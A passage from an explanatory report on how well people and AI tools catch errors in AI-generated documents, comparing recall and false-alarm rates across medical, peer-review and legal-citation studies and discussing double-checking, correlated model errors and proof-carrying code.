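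The main reply is that only the user knows what the output is for. Htin concedes that developers can't monitor countless uses or foresee every type of harm. OpenAI can't tell whether a paragraph will end up in a private note or a court filing, so it can't decide how carefully someone should check it. That is a good reason to leave the final check to the user, but it doesn't excuse companies for hiding what a tool failed to search, because that information matters for almost any use.

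The reply is also less convincing for tools that serve a single profession. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, so it knows that the output may affect patients. In its terms, it tells customers to "always verify the information" and not to use the product to analyse medical images. OpenAI could also test the product on common clinical tasks and publish the error rates, which would cost far less than having every hospital run the same tests.

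## Which checkers catch the most AI errors when measured?

A hospital could learn from published error rates how often a tool makes mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes its doctors would catch. Court records and lists of faulty papers can't show this either, because they contain only the errors that someone noticed.

### What records of caught errors leave out

Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions for the wording judges use when they can't find a cited case. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, 111 decisions flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. There were seven such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 54 of the decisions, the court mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so 211 is probably too low even as a count of the fictitious cases in filings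 that courts caught. Zheng, who is building a citation checker, calls it a minimum.

Recall, the share of errors a checker catches, can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include missed errors. The published decisions would look the same whether Canadian courts and tribunals caught nine in ten of about 123 filings with fictitious cases or one in ten of 1,110. Recall can't be calculated for ACL's screen of accepted papers or the Lancet audit for the same reason.

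The number of AI-assisted filings is also missing, so nobody can calculate what share of them contained a fictitious case. The rise from seven decisions to 80 could mean that more people were drafting with AI, that they were checking less, or that judges had learned to look for fictitious cases.

Knowing how many documents there are helps only if someone examines them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The scribe produced 7,545 notes, but the doctors evaluated only 356 of them (4.7 per cent) for errors.

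Researchers can avoid both problems by planting errors in a document, since they then know how many there are to find. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI makes by itself.

### Doctors checking drafts they will send

Some of the best evidence on producers comes from medicine. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit every draft before "sending" it, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

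The clinical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If that range applies to each faulty draft, recall was 25 to 35 per cent. According to Medical Economics, all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, although 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe.

The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. An error survived in a much larger share, so doctors must have edited many of the drafts and still left an error in. An edit is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked the facts.

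Automation bias may explain some of this. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied too heavily on decision aids and missed the aids' errors, especially when the aid seemed reliable. In other experiments, however, people abandoned a computer's advice faster than a person's after seeing the same error. Biro and colleagues' simulation can't separate automation bias from ordinary haste, because every draft came from AI. To separate the two, some doctors would need to check the same replies believing that a colleague had written them.

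Doctors did better at catching an invented treatment in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The omissions seem to have been minor, since the same doctors left out the same items 21 times out of 36 when they wrote notes by hand. One invented item is too few to estimate how often doctors catch such errors.

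*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports the highest figure for human checkers. Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a reduction of about 88 per cent. Misheard words are probably easier to notice than a chatbot's fluent mistakes because they often make no sense in their sentences. Omissions may be especially hard to find, according to the review.

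Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. The same review describes simulations in which software took about a minute to draft a note for a 15-minute consultation, and doctors needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors found that AI-drafted replies often create more editing work than they save.

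Doctors in ordinary practice vary in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners that included 141 users of AI scribes, 44 per cent said they found errors in 10 to 30 per cent of documents. While 41 per cent corrected nearly every document, 16 per cent corrected a tenth or fewer. Those who corrected few may have had better software or read the notes less carefully. We can't tell which from a survey, because it also records only the errors that doctors noticed.

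### Peer reviewers and planted errors

In a 1998 study of peer review, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, a recall of 25 per cent.

The researchers also randomly assigned some reviewers to sign their reports and some to see the authors' names. Neither signing nor seeing the names made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found, though signing may change how a reviewer words a report.

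Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent. Training some reviewers between papers had only a small effect. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

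A reviewer can give an editor good advice without listing every fault, since one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, over 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed that the paper's method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with under 40 per cent of the other reviewers. Missing many errors is more serious when the paper is accepted, because readers may assume that the reviewers would have found anything important.

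These results are well below the figures in the 40-citation memo example, where the producer found 90 per cent of the errors and each recipient found 70 per cent. If they each found 30 per cent instead, the total cost would be £3,620 if the producer checked, £5,100 if all five recipients checked and £5,000 if nobody did. The producer should still check, but each recipient would spend £320 to save £300.

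The planted errors were mostly about research methods, though, and finding those takes judgment. Someone who looks up each of 40 citations should find more than 30 per cent of the fakes. The comparison is more relevant to a committee that reads the memo and decides whether it seems sound.

### AI reviewers on similar tests

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its reasoning setting on high, found the most errors, 71, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Litvak also mentions a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight fields and whose best system found 71.6 per cent of them.

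The best AI systems had more than double the human reviewers' recall, and the worst had about the same recall as the humans, but the AI systems and humans took different tests. The models quickly found Litvak's first set of errors, so he made harder ones by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Recall therefore depends partly on how hard the experimenter makes the test. No human reviewers took Litvak's test, and an AI model judged whether each comment matched a planted error, with Litvak checking only some of the results.

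Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their advance plan. A careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but none of the systems flagged that possibility.

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, or four cents for each planted error it found. The tool Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found 57 errors, at $8.77 each. These prices leave out the time someone needs to read the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and nobody measured how many of those that didn't match a planted error were right. If each comment takes two minutes to assess, a person needs about an hour and 42 minutes per paper, which costs about £137 at £80 an hour.

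Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave 12 AI systems both the altered and original versions. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the comments on the original papers were clearly false. Among the leading systems' comments on mathematics, however, 30 per cent were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Other AI models made many of these judgments, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

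The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence instruction to write a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 per cent. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3 per cent. A recipient therefore learns very little from "We ran it through an AI checker" unless the producer names the checker and its settings.

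Detailed instructions helped most of the systems. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, found 28.8 per cent of the astrophysics errors with short instructions and 61.0 per cent with detailed ones. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote programs to check calculations only with the detailed instructions.

Misdescribed citations were the hardest of the four kinds of error to catch. Zubeldia and colleagues created them by changing what a paper said about a real source, for example by reversing the source's conclusion. In astrophysics, no general model or agent found more than 27 per cent of these errors. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, found 47 per cent and was the only one required to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them but never did.

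This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53 per cent of the citation errors, while three other systems found 58 to 60 per cent. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models already knew that literature better. Opening the source therefore helps most on unfamiliar subjects, where a human checker is also more likely to need it.

### The Princeton benchmark of legal citations

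Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI can check court filings. Their Princeton University benchmark has 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were using chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are language models' statements about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

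They gave several models access to web searches and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and tested them on 390 of the passages. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a recall of 84.4 per cent and a precision of 40.8 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, had a lower recall (62.8 per cent) but a much higher precision (76.1 per cent). Recall varied greatly by type of error:

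| Planted error | GPT-5 with search | Claude Opus 4.8 with search |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| One or two words of a quotation are wrong | 95% | 72% |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | 4% |

The models do well on the errors that a person can also check most quickly. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues say the models do poorly on page numbers because free databases often lack the official numbering. Lawyers who pay for Westlaw or LexisNexis can see that numbering.

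#### What F1 measures, and what false alarms cost

Liu and colleagues combine precision (P) and recall (R) into a single score, F1, which equals 2PR / (P + R) and stays close to the lower of the two. The council officer who flags all 200 citations has perfect recall but 5 per cent precision, so his F1 is under 10 per cent, whereas a simple average would give him 52.5 per cent. Opus 4.8 has an F1 of 68.8 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for GPT-5.

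F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a missed error can cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 errors. At the benchmark's rates, GPT-5 would raise about 207 flags and find 84 of the errors, while Opus 4.8 would raise about 83 flags and find 63. If a person takes six minutes to check each flag, using GPT-5 adds about 12 hours of work and finds about 22 more errors. At £80 an hour, that is roughly £46 for each extra error, which is worth paying if a false citation would cost someone £500.

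Precision should be lower on real briefs because they should have fewer errors than the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations are faulty. If only one citation in 20 were faulty and the models flagged sound citations at the same rate, precision would fall to roughly 10 per cent for GPT-5 and roughly 34 per cent for Opus 4.8. GPT-5 would then raise about ten flags for each real error it found, and a busy clerk might stop checking them.

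Many false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test passages included 132 sound citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them, GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent, and Opus 4.8 flagged about 11 per cent. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of those it didn't flag by searching elsewhere, for instance by finding another court's opinion that cited the same case. Better access to court opinions would improve both recall and precision, even without a better model.

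A few apparent false alarms turned out to be real errors. GPT-5 flagged more than ten mistakes in the original briefs that lawyers had missed years before, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. Liu and colleagues corrected their answer key.

GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per passage, although half the passages had at most two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps about 30 per cent of the time, sometimes after repeating searches that had already failed. Whole briefs will be harder to check, since the longest one Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations.

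### Asking a model to check its own draft

In most of these tests, models check other people's work, but a producer in a hurry is more likely to ask the chatbot that wrote a draft whether it is correct. Part of Zubeldia and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors in the machine learning papers and then reviewed those papers with no memory of what it had changed. With the short instruction, it found 11 per cent of the errors, about the same as the 12 per cent it found in the astrophysics papers, where a Claude model had planted them.

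So Gemini wasn't noticeably worse at finding errors it had planted, but it found so few errors in either field that a difference would be hard to see. An error a model makes on instruction also differs from one it makes by accident. If a chatbot invents a source because the title fits a pattern in its training data, the same pattern may make the source look right when it rereads the draft.

Whether a model can look things up probably matters more than which model does the checking. On the Princeton benchmark, GPT-5's recall was 58 per cent without search and 84 per cent with it. A chatbot that rereads its draft without opening any sources is only reviewing it. The lawyer in *Noland* ran his brief through three other AI models, and 21 fake quotations still reached the court.

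### How checking can grow while error rates fall

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had been the default for free users between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of citations from the earliest models were false, compared with 1.23 per cent from the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1.

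Even if the share of false citations had kept falling, the newer models cited more cases in each document, and somebody has to open all of them to find the false ones. Suppose an older model writes a brief with ten citations, a quarter of them false, and a newer one writes a brief with 30, of which 5 per cent are false. At six minutes per citation, checking takes one hour for the first brief and three for the second, although the expected number of false citations falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The checker opens an average of 20 sources for each false one in the second brief, compared with four in the first, and may well start to skip some after so many sound citations.

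The newer models also cite less famous cases, which a lawyer is less likely to recognise. Other courts had typically cited the cases in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, but the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. Liu and colleagues expect the number of filings to grow too, because AI makes them cheaper to write.

### A tutor who checks before release

Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a UK university in which one tutor checked AI output for many students. The course has two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, each worth 50 marks in a single exam. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM to turn course documents into podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. The tutor, whom the students knew, compared everything with the sources, corrected it, and released it with the label "AI-generated and academically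 verified". The microeconomics half got no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

Each year had 85 students. The average macroeconomics mark rose by 0.73, while the average microeconomics mark fell by 1.61. Dang and Nguyen estimate the benefit as the difference between these changes, 2.34 marks. This assumes that without the materials, macroeconomics marks would have fallen as much as microeconomics marks did.

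About three-quarters of the gain came from the weakest fifth of students. The number of macroeconomics marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, fell from 20 to 9, while the number in microeconomics rose from 6 to 16. This result holds when Dang and Nguyen remove the lowest-scoring students of the earlier year, but the average gain shrinks to 1.56 marks without the bottom five and is no longer statistically significant.

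Dang and Nguyen argue that weaker students gain most from having someone else check AI material because they are the least able to judge whether it is right. The study can't confirm this. The comparison group got no AI materials, so the gain may come from having extra podcasts and quizzes, whoever checked them. Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics. Nobody received unchecked materials, so the study doesn't compare a tutor's checking with the students' own.

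In Dang and Nguyen's study, the tutor spent about 2.5 hours producing and checking five weeks of materials, mostly on checking. That is less than two minutes for each of the 85 students. If every student had spent 2.5 hours, the total would have been more than 210 hours. But Dang and Nguyen don't report how many errors the tutor found or missed, so her recall is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the label made students more or less careful. One said that after seeing it, "I relaxed and actually learned". Another said it made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the material was right. If checking became careless but the label stayed, the first student would be more exposed to the errors.

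### Recall compared

| Checker | Errors | Recall | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors editing AI replies to patients | Errors in the drafts | About 25–35% | Not reported | Biro and colleagues, in epocrates |
| People correcting speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant errors | About 88% fewer errors afterwards | 4.5 minutes a note, in simulations of AI drafts | *For the record* |
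| Peer reviewers, 1998 | Weaknesses in a medical paper | 25% | Not reported | Godlee |
| Peer reviewers, 2008 | Major errors of method | 29–33% | Not reported | Schroter and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Psychology papers, including deletions | 71% | $0.30 a paper, plus reading 51 comments | Litvak |
| Skepthical | Astrophysics papers | 71% overall, 47% for citations | 3% of comments on the original papers were false | Zubeldia and colleagues |
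| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Machine learning papers | 81% overall, 58% for citations | At least 11% of comments on the original papers were false | Zubeldia and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with search | Legal citations | 84% | 59% of flags were false | Liu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | Legal citations | 63% | 24% of flags were false | Liu and colleagues |
| Tutor checking study materials | Errors in AI drafts | Not measured | 2.5 hours for five weeks of materials | Dang and Nguyen |

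The AI checkers mostly have higher recall than the people, but each row involves different errors, and no study tested people and AI on the same ones. The figures support running an automated check for sources that don't exist, which costs little and finds nearly all of them. They are weaker evidence that AI can replace a person who opens a source to see whether it supports the claim, since none of these studies measured how well people do that.

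None of these studies varied only who had the duty to check. Godlee and colleagues came closest by varying whether reviewers signed their reports, but all the participants were reviewers. Dang and Nguyen write that research on AI teaching materials has not treated who checks as a variable, and propose randomly giving students checked or unchecked versions of the same materials. A more direct test would give two groups the same faulty memo, sources and amount of time. One group would have to issue the memo under their own names and the other would have to make a decision based on it, so any difference in the share of errors they caught would come from their roles.

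## Do two responsible checkers catch more than one?

The recall figures so far describe one checker at a time. But an opponent and a judge may also check a court filing after the filer has, and an audit report needs a second partner's approval. How many more errors a second checker catches depends on whether the two miss the same ones, and on whether each takes as much care as they would alone.

### The arithmetic of a second check

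Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of the errors and another misses a share m₂. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past both is m₁ × m₂. Two checkers who each miss 20 per cent would then let 4 per cent through.

Some errors are hard for everybody to see, however, so the misses usually overlap by more than chance. The correlation between them, r, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when two equally good checkers miss exactly the same errors. The share that survives both checks is

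m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors, the square root is 0.16. At r = 0.5, the second term adds 8 percentage points to the 4 per cent of errors that would survive independent checks, so 12 per cent survive, three times as many. In the memo with 40 citations, r would be about 0.25 if the recipient found only 35 per cent of the errors the producer had missed, instead of his usual 70 per cent.

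The formula treats m₁ and m₂ as fixed, but a checker may check less carefully when she knows that someone else will check too. If each relies on the other and misses 45 per cent of the errors, about 20 per cent get past both even when the misses are independent, which is about the same as with one careful checker who misses 20 per cent.

| Each checker misses | Survive at r = 0 | Survive at r = 0.3 | Survive at r = 0.5 |
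|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 31% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 45% | 20% | 28% | 33% |

When the correlation between two checkers' misses is r = 0.5, the second checker adds no benefit if slackening raises each one's miss rate from 20 to 31 per cent. If they slacken further, the pair misses more errors than one careful person.

Each of two checkers can sensibly put in less effort. If her colleague will find 80 per cent of the errors she lets through, a checker's own work prevents only a fifth of the losses it would prevent if she worked alone. But her colleague can reason the same way, so both may check less carefully.

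### Nurses who check each other's doses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), found 13 studies, and only one of the three good-quality studies showed fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a reduction of 29 per cent. A careful and independent second nurse should achieve a much larger reduction.

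A second checker may add little because the second check is seldom independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes her team's observations of more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double checks for nearly 70 per cent of the doses, but nurses shared information during 93 per cent of these checks, and only 1 per cent were truly independent. The team found no link between the required checks and fewer errors. Nurses who chose to double-check when the policy didn't require it did make fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they had a real doubt.

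Other studies show how a double check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that contained the error but missed it. In the other 15 they apparently never checked that step. In a hospital training exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six of eight planted hazards but completed only one of the seven items in the double check.

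Randomised trials give more support to double-checking. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) put pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found a planted dosing error, compared with two of the 22 told to check singly. The double check helped, but two-thirds of the pairs using it still missed the error.

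Westbrook's team then tested double checks that really were independent. She reports that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone, but this seems to describe each nurse's performance rather than the pair's. A pair found 78 per cent of the errors, compared with 66 per cent for a nurse checking alone. If both nurses had kept up their solo rate and missed errors independently, the pair would have found 89 per cent.

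Only experienced nurses benefited from pairing, with their detection rate rising from 63 per cent alone to 83 per cent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors among 4,417 children. That supports her case against the usual shared check, but her own trial suggests that it is worth having two experienced nurses check the most dangerous doses separately.

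### Knowing that someone else is checking

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at US nuclear plants, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could make the plants less secure. One cause might defeat all the guards at once ("common-mode error"), each guard might leave the work to the others ("social shirking"), or managers might take more risks because they felt well protected ("overcompensation"). All three could affect checking. Two checkers may trust the same faulty database, each may rely on the other, and a producer may issue a rougher draft because she expects an editor to fix it.

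Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument on a computer, and the results supported two of its three mechanisms. Such a simulation can show that extra guards might backfire, but not how often they do. Sagan accepted that his argument was a reason to plan carefully, not proof that more guards never help.

Experiments on effort are more encouraging, at least when the checkers can't see each other's results. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched grainy images for a rare letter E, a task modelled on reading mammograms. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets. Others believed they had a partner whose results they couldn't see. Together, these pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two independent solo searchers. The pairs also averaged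 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between first and second searchers was statistically significant, but the difference between second searchers and people working alone was not. In the last part of the test, when the marks stopped, pairs still found about 67 per cent of the targets.

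Cymek also describes earlier studies with worse results. In two aviation experiments, crews of two noticed no more autopilot failures than one person did. In another study, people spent less time reviewing a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had reviewed it first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. So a second checker may take the least care when the first is usually right, which is a concern for anyone who checks the work of an AI system that is right 19 times in 20.

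Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a similar question with 42 students and a robotic arm. The students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, and half of them received boards on which the robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects correctly. Students who searched after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five it missed, while students working alone found 4.2 of those five, even though the two groups searched for about as long and covered about as much of each board.

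The robot and student together still let through only 1.7 of 96 defects. But if the students had stayed as attentive as those working alone, the number would have been 0.8.

### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

These studies haven't shown that AI models check less carefully when there is another checker, but their errors overlap a great deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

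Kim and colleagues' figure leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it isn't the r in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding, for example, whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that value, two checkers who each miss 20 per cent of errors would together miss about 10 per cent.

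Kohli converts the correlation, r, into a number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models. Nine models give about 2.2 votes, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Correlation could be lower for errors with a definite answer, such as a missing source.

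Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models and still got only about two votes by the same measure. But they found that choosing the members of a small panel well helps. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with less accurate models that made different errors. The panels became more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

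A smaller experiment comes closer to checking a document. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and talk scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Claude reviewed them in a new session, without the conversation that had produced them, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| | GPT-5.4 found the error | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
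| Claude found the error | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

If the two models' misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have got past both. The actual number was 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. The two models together found 85 errors, or 57 per cent, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64, or 43 per cent.

Some of that gain comes from GPT-5.4 being the better checker rather than a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Song matched the models' comments to the planted errors automatically. Other pairings of the same reviews found as few as 45 per cent of the errors. The models from other companies also raised their own kind of false alarm, often reporting that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

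Extra AI checkers can add little when the best one is already good. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed code that describes computer chips. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4 per cent of the time, the same as the best single model. Across all 12 models, reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug only 59 times. Sending work back whenever any one of several such reviewers objects would catch a few more bugs but also cause more false alarms.

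#### Models that favour their own output

A model that overrates its own output would be a poor choice to check it. Recent findings on this self-preference are mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, nine marked their own down, and three did neither. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that judges favoured related models in most pairings. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found that judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family of models. *M-GATE* (2026), which tests translation, found the effect mainly in Google's judge, and little or none in Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

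Using another company's model may not remove the bias, because models also tend to prefer one another's writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, in 77 to 95 per cent of choices, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, though a small one remains possible. These studies measured preferences rather than missed errors, but a checker that prefers fluent AI prose may be slower to doubt its claims.

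In *Noland*, three models missed the lawyer's 21 false quotations. According to Mixon, he used Claude, Gemini and Grok to check for errors in a brief that ChatGPT had edited, and didn't read the final version himself. Mixon writes that each model was given properly formatted citations and couldn't detect that they were invented. If so, all three lacked the same evidence, and a fourth would hardly have helped. But we can't tell from one case how often models miss the same errors.

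### Keeping both checks honest

The surest way to lower r is to give the checkers different evidence. Two models that search the same free database of court opinions will both have trouble verifying a case it doesn't contain. If one checker runs a program that looks up every citation and the other opens the sources behind the main claims, a gap in the database won't necessarily make both checks fail.

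Dividing the work also removes the temptation to be less careful, because neither checker can count on the other to catch missed errors. Suppose a council has two officers and 40 citations to check. Both could check all 40, or one could check the citations while the other tests the calculations and looks for missing studies. Dividing the work this way means each kind of error gets only one check, so it suits errors that a single careful person usually finds.

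When two people check the same thing, the second should work without seeing the first one's findings. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of how to improve the practice, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order, with no cues from the first. This takes time, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. Nurses told Westbrook's team that it wasn't feasible on busy wards. Independent checking makes most sense for the few claims that would do serious harm if wrong, like the four citations the lender's loan depended on.

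#### Planting known errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so checking gets harder as AI output improves. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images. An organisation could do the same with documents by adding false citations at random, keeping a secret list, and telling each checker afterwards which ones she missed. Cymek suggests this kind of feedback as a remedy for reduced effort.

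Planted errors also measure recall. If a checker finds 14 out of 20, her recall is probably between 46 and 88 per cent, so a small team would need months of results to get a useful figure. A team can test an AI checker on thousands of planted errors in a day. The errors have to resemble real ones, and someone must remove them all before the document goes out.

Estimating the number of errors from the overlap between two blind checkers can give too low a figure. In Song's experiment, which had 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 of the 56 that Claude found, or 62.5 per cent. If GPT-5.4 had found the same share of all errors, there would have been about 102. This estimate is a third too low because both models missed many of the same errors, and nobody would have known that without the list of planted errors.

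#### Naming who is liable

Two people jointly responsible for "checking the memo" can each blame the other for a false citation. It is better to make one person responsible for each type of error. The consultant could answer for invented sources and omitted studies, and the council's officer for whether the evidence fits the city's own housing. If the officer also samples her citations, she should remain liable for any false ones he misses, so that his check gives her no reason to be less careful.

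Cymek proposes stressing each person's accountability for the result, but none of these experiments made different people liable for different errors. The argument for doing that comes from the economics of liability and from evidence that people do less when their own contribution is hard to identify. An AI checker can't be liable for anything, so the person named as responsible for its task should be whoever chose the tool and decided what it could look up.

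## Can the producer supply evidence that makes checking cheap?

Even if the consultant is accountable for invented sources, the council's officer has to trust her care or repeat her work, unless she has to supply evidence with the memo that he can test much faster than he could check the whole memo. Computer scientists have developed the strictest version of this idea, for programs and mathematical proofs.

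### Proof-carrying code

An operating system sometimes has to run small programs from outsiders. A network tool, for example, may need to run its own filter on every incoming packet, but a faulty filter could corrupt the system's memory. The system could monitor every step the filter takes, but that slows the filter down. It could accept filters only from trusted programmers, but they make mistakes too.

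George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a framework in which the supplier does the hard part, proving that the code is safe, so that the computer receiving it can check it quickly and easily. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a packet filter may read only the packet it is examining. The supplier sends the filter with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software works out from the code exactly what needs proving, and a small checker confirms that the attached proof proves it.

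Suppose a producer sends a packet filter with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. Finding the proof can take ingenuity, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the filter. If someone alters it in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered filter still obeys the policy. But the proof covers only the policy, so a filter that obeys it while discarding the wrong packets will pass.

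### Seventeen million lines in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs as code. It turns the code into basic logical steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each one. An author can find the proof by any method, because Lean accepts it only if every step passes the kernel's check.

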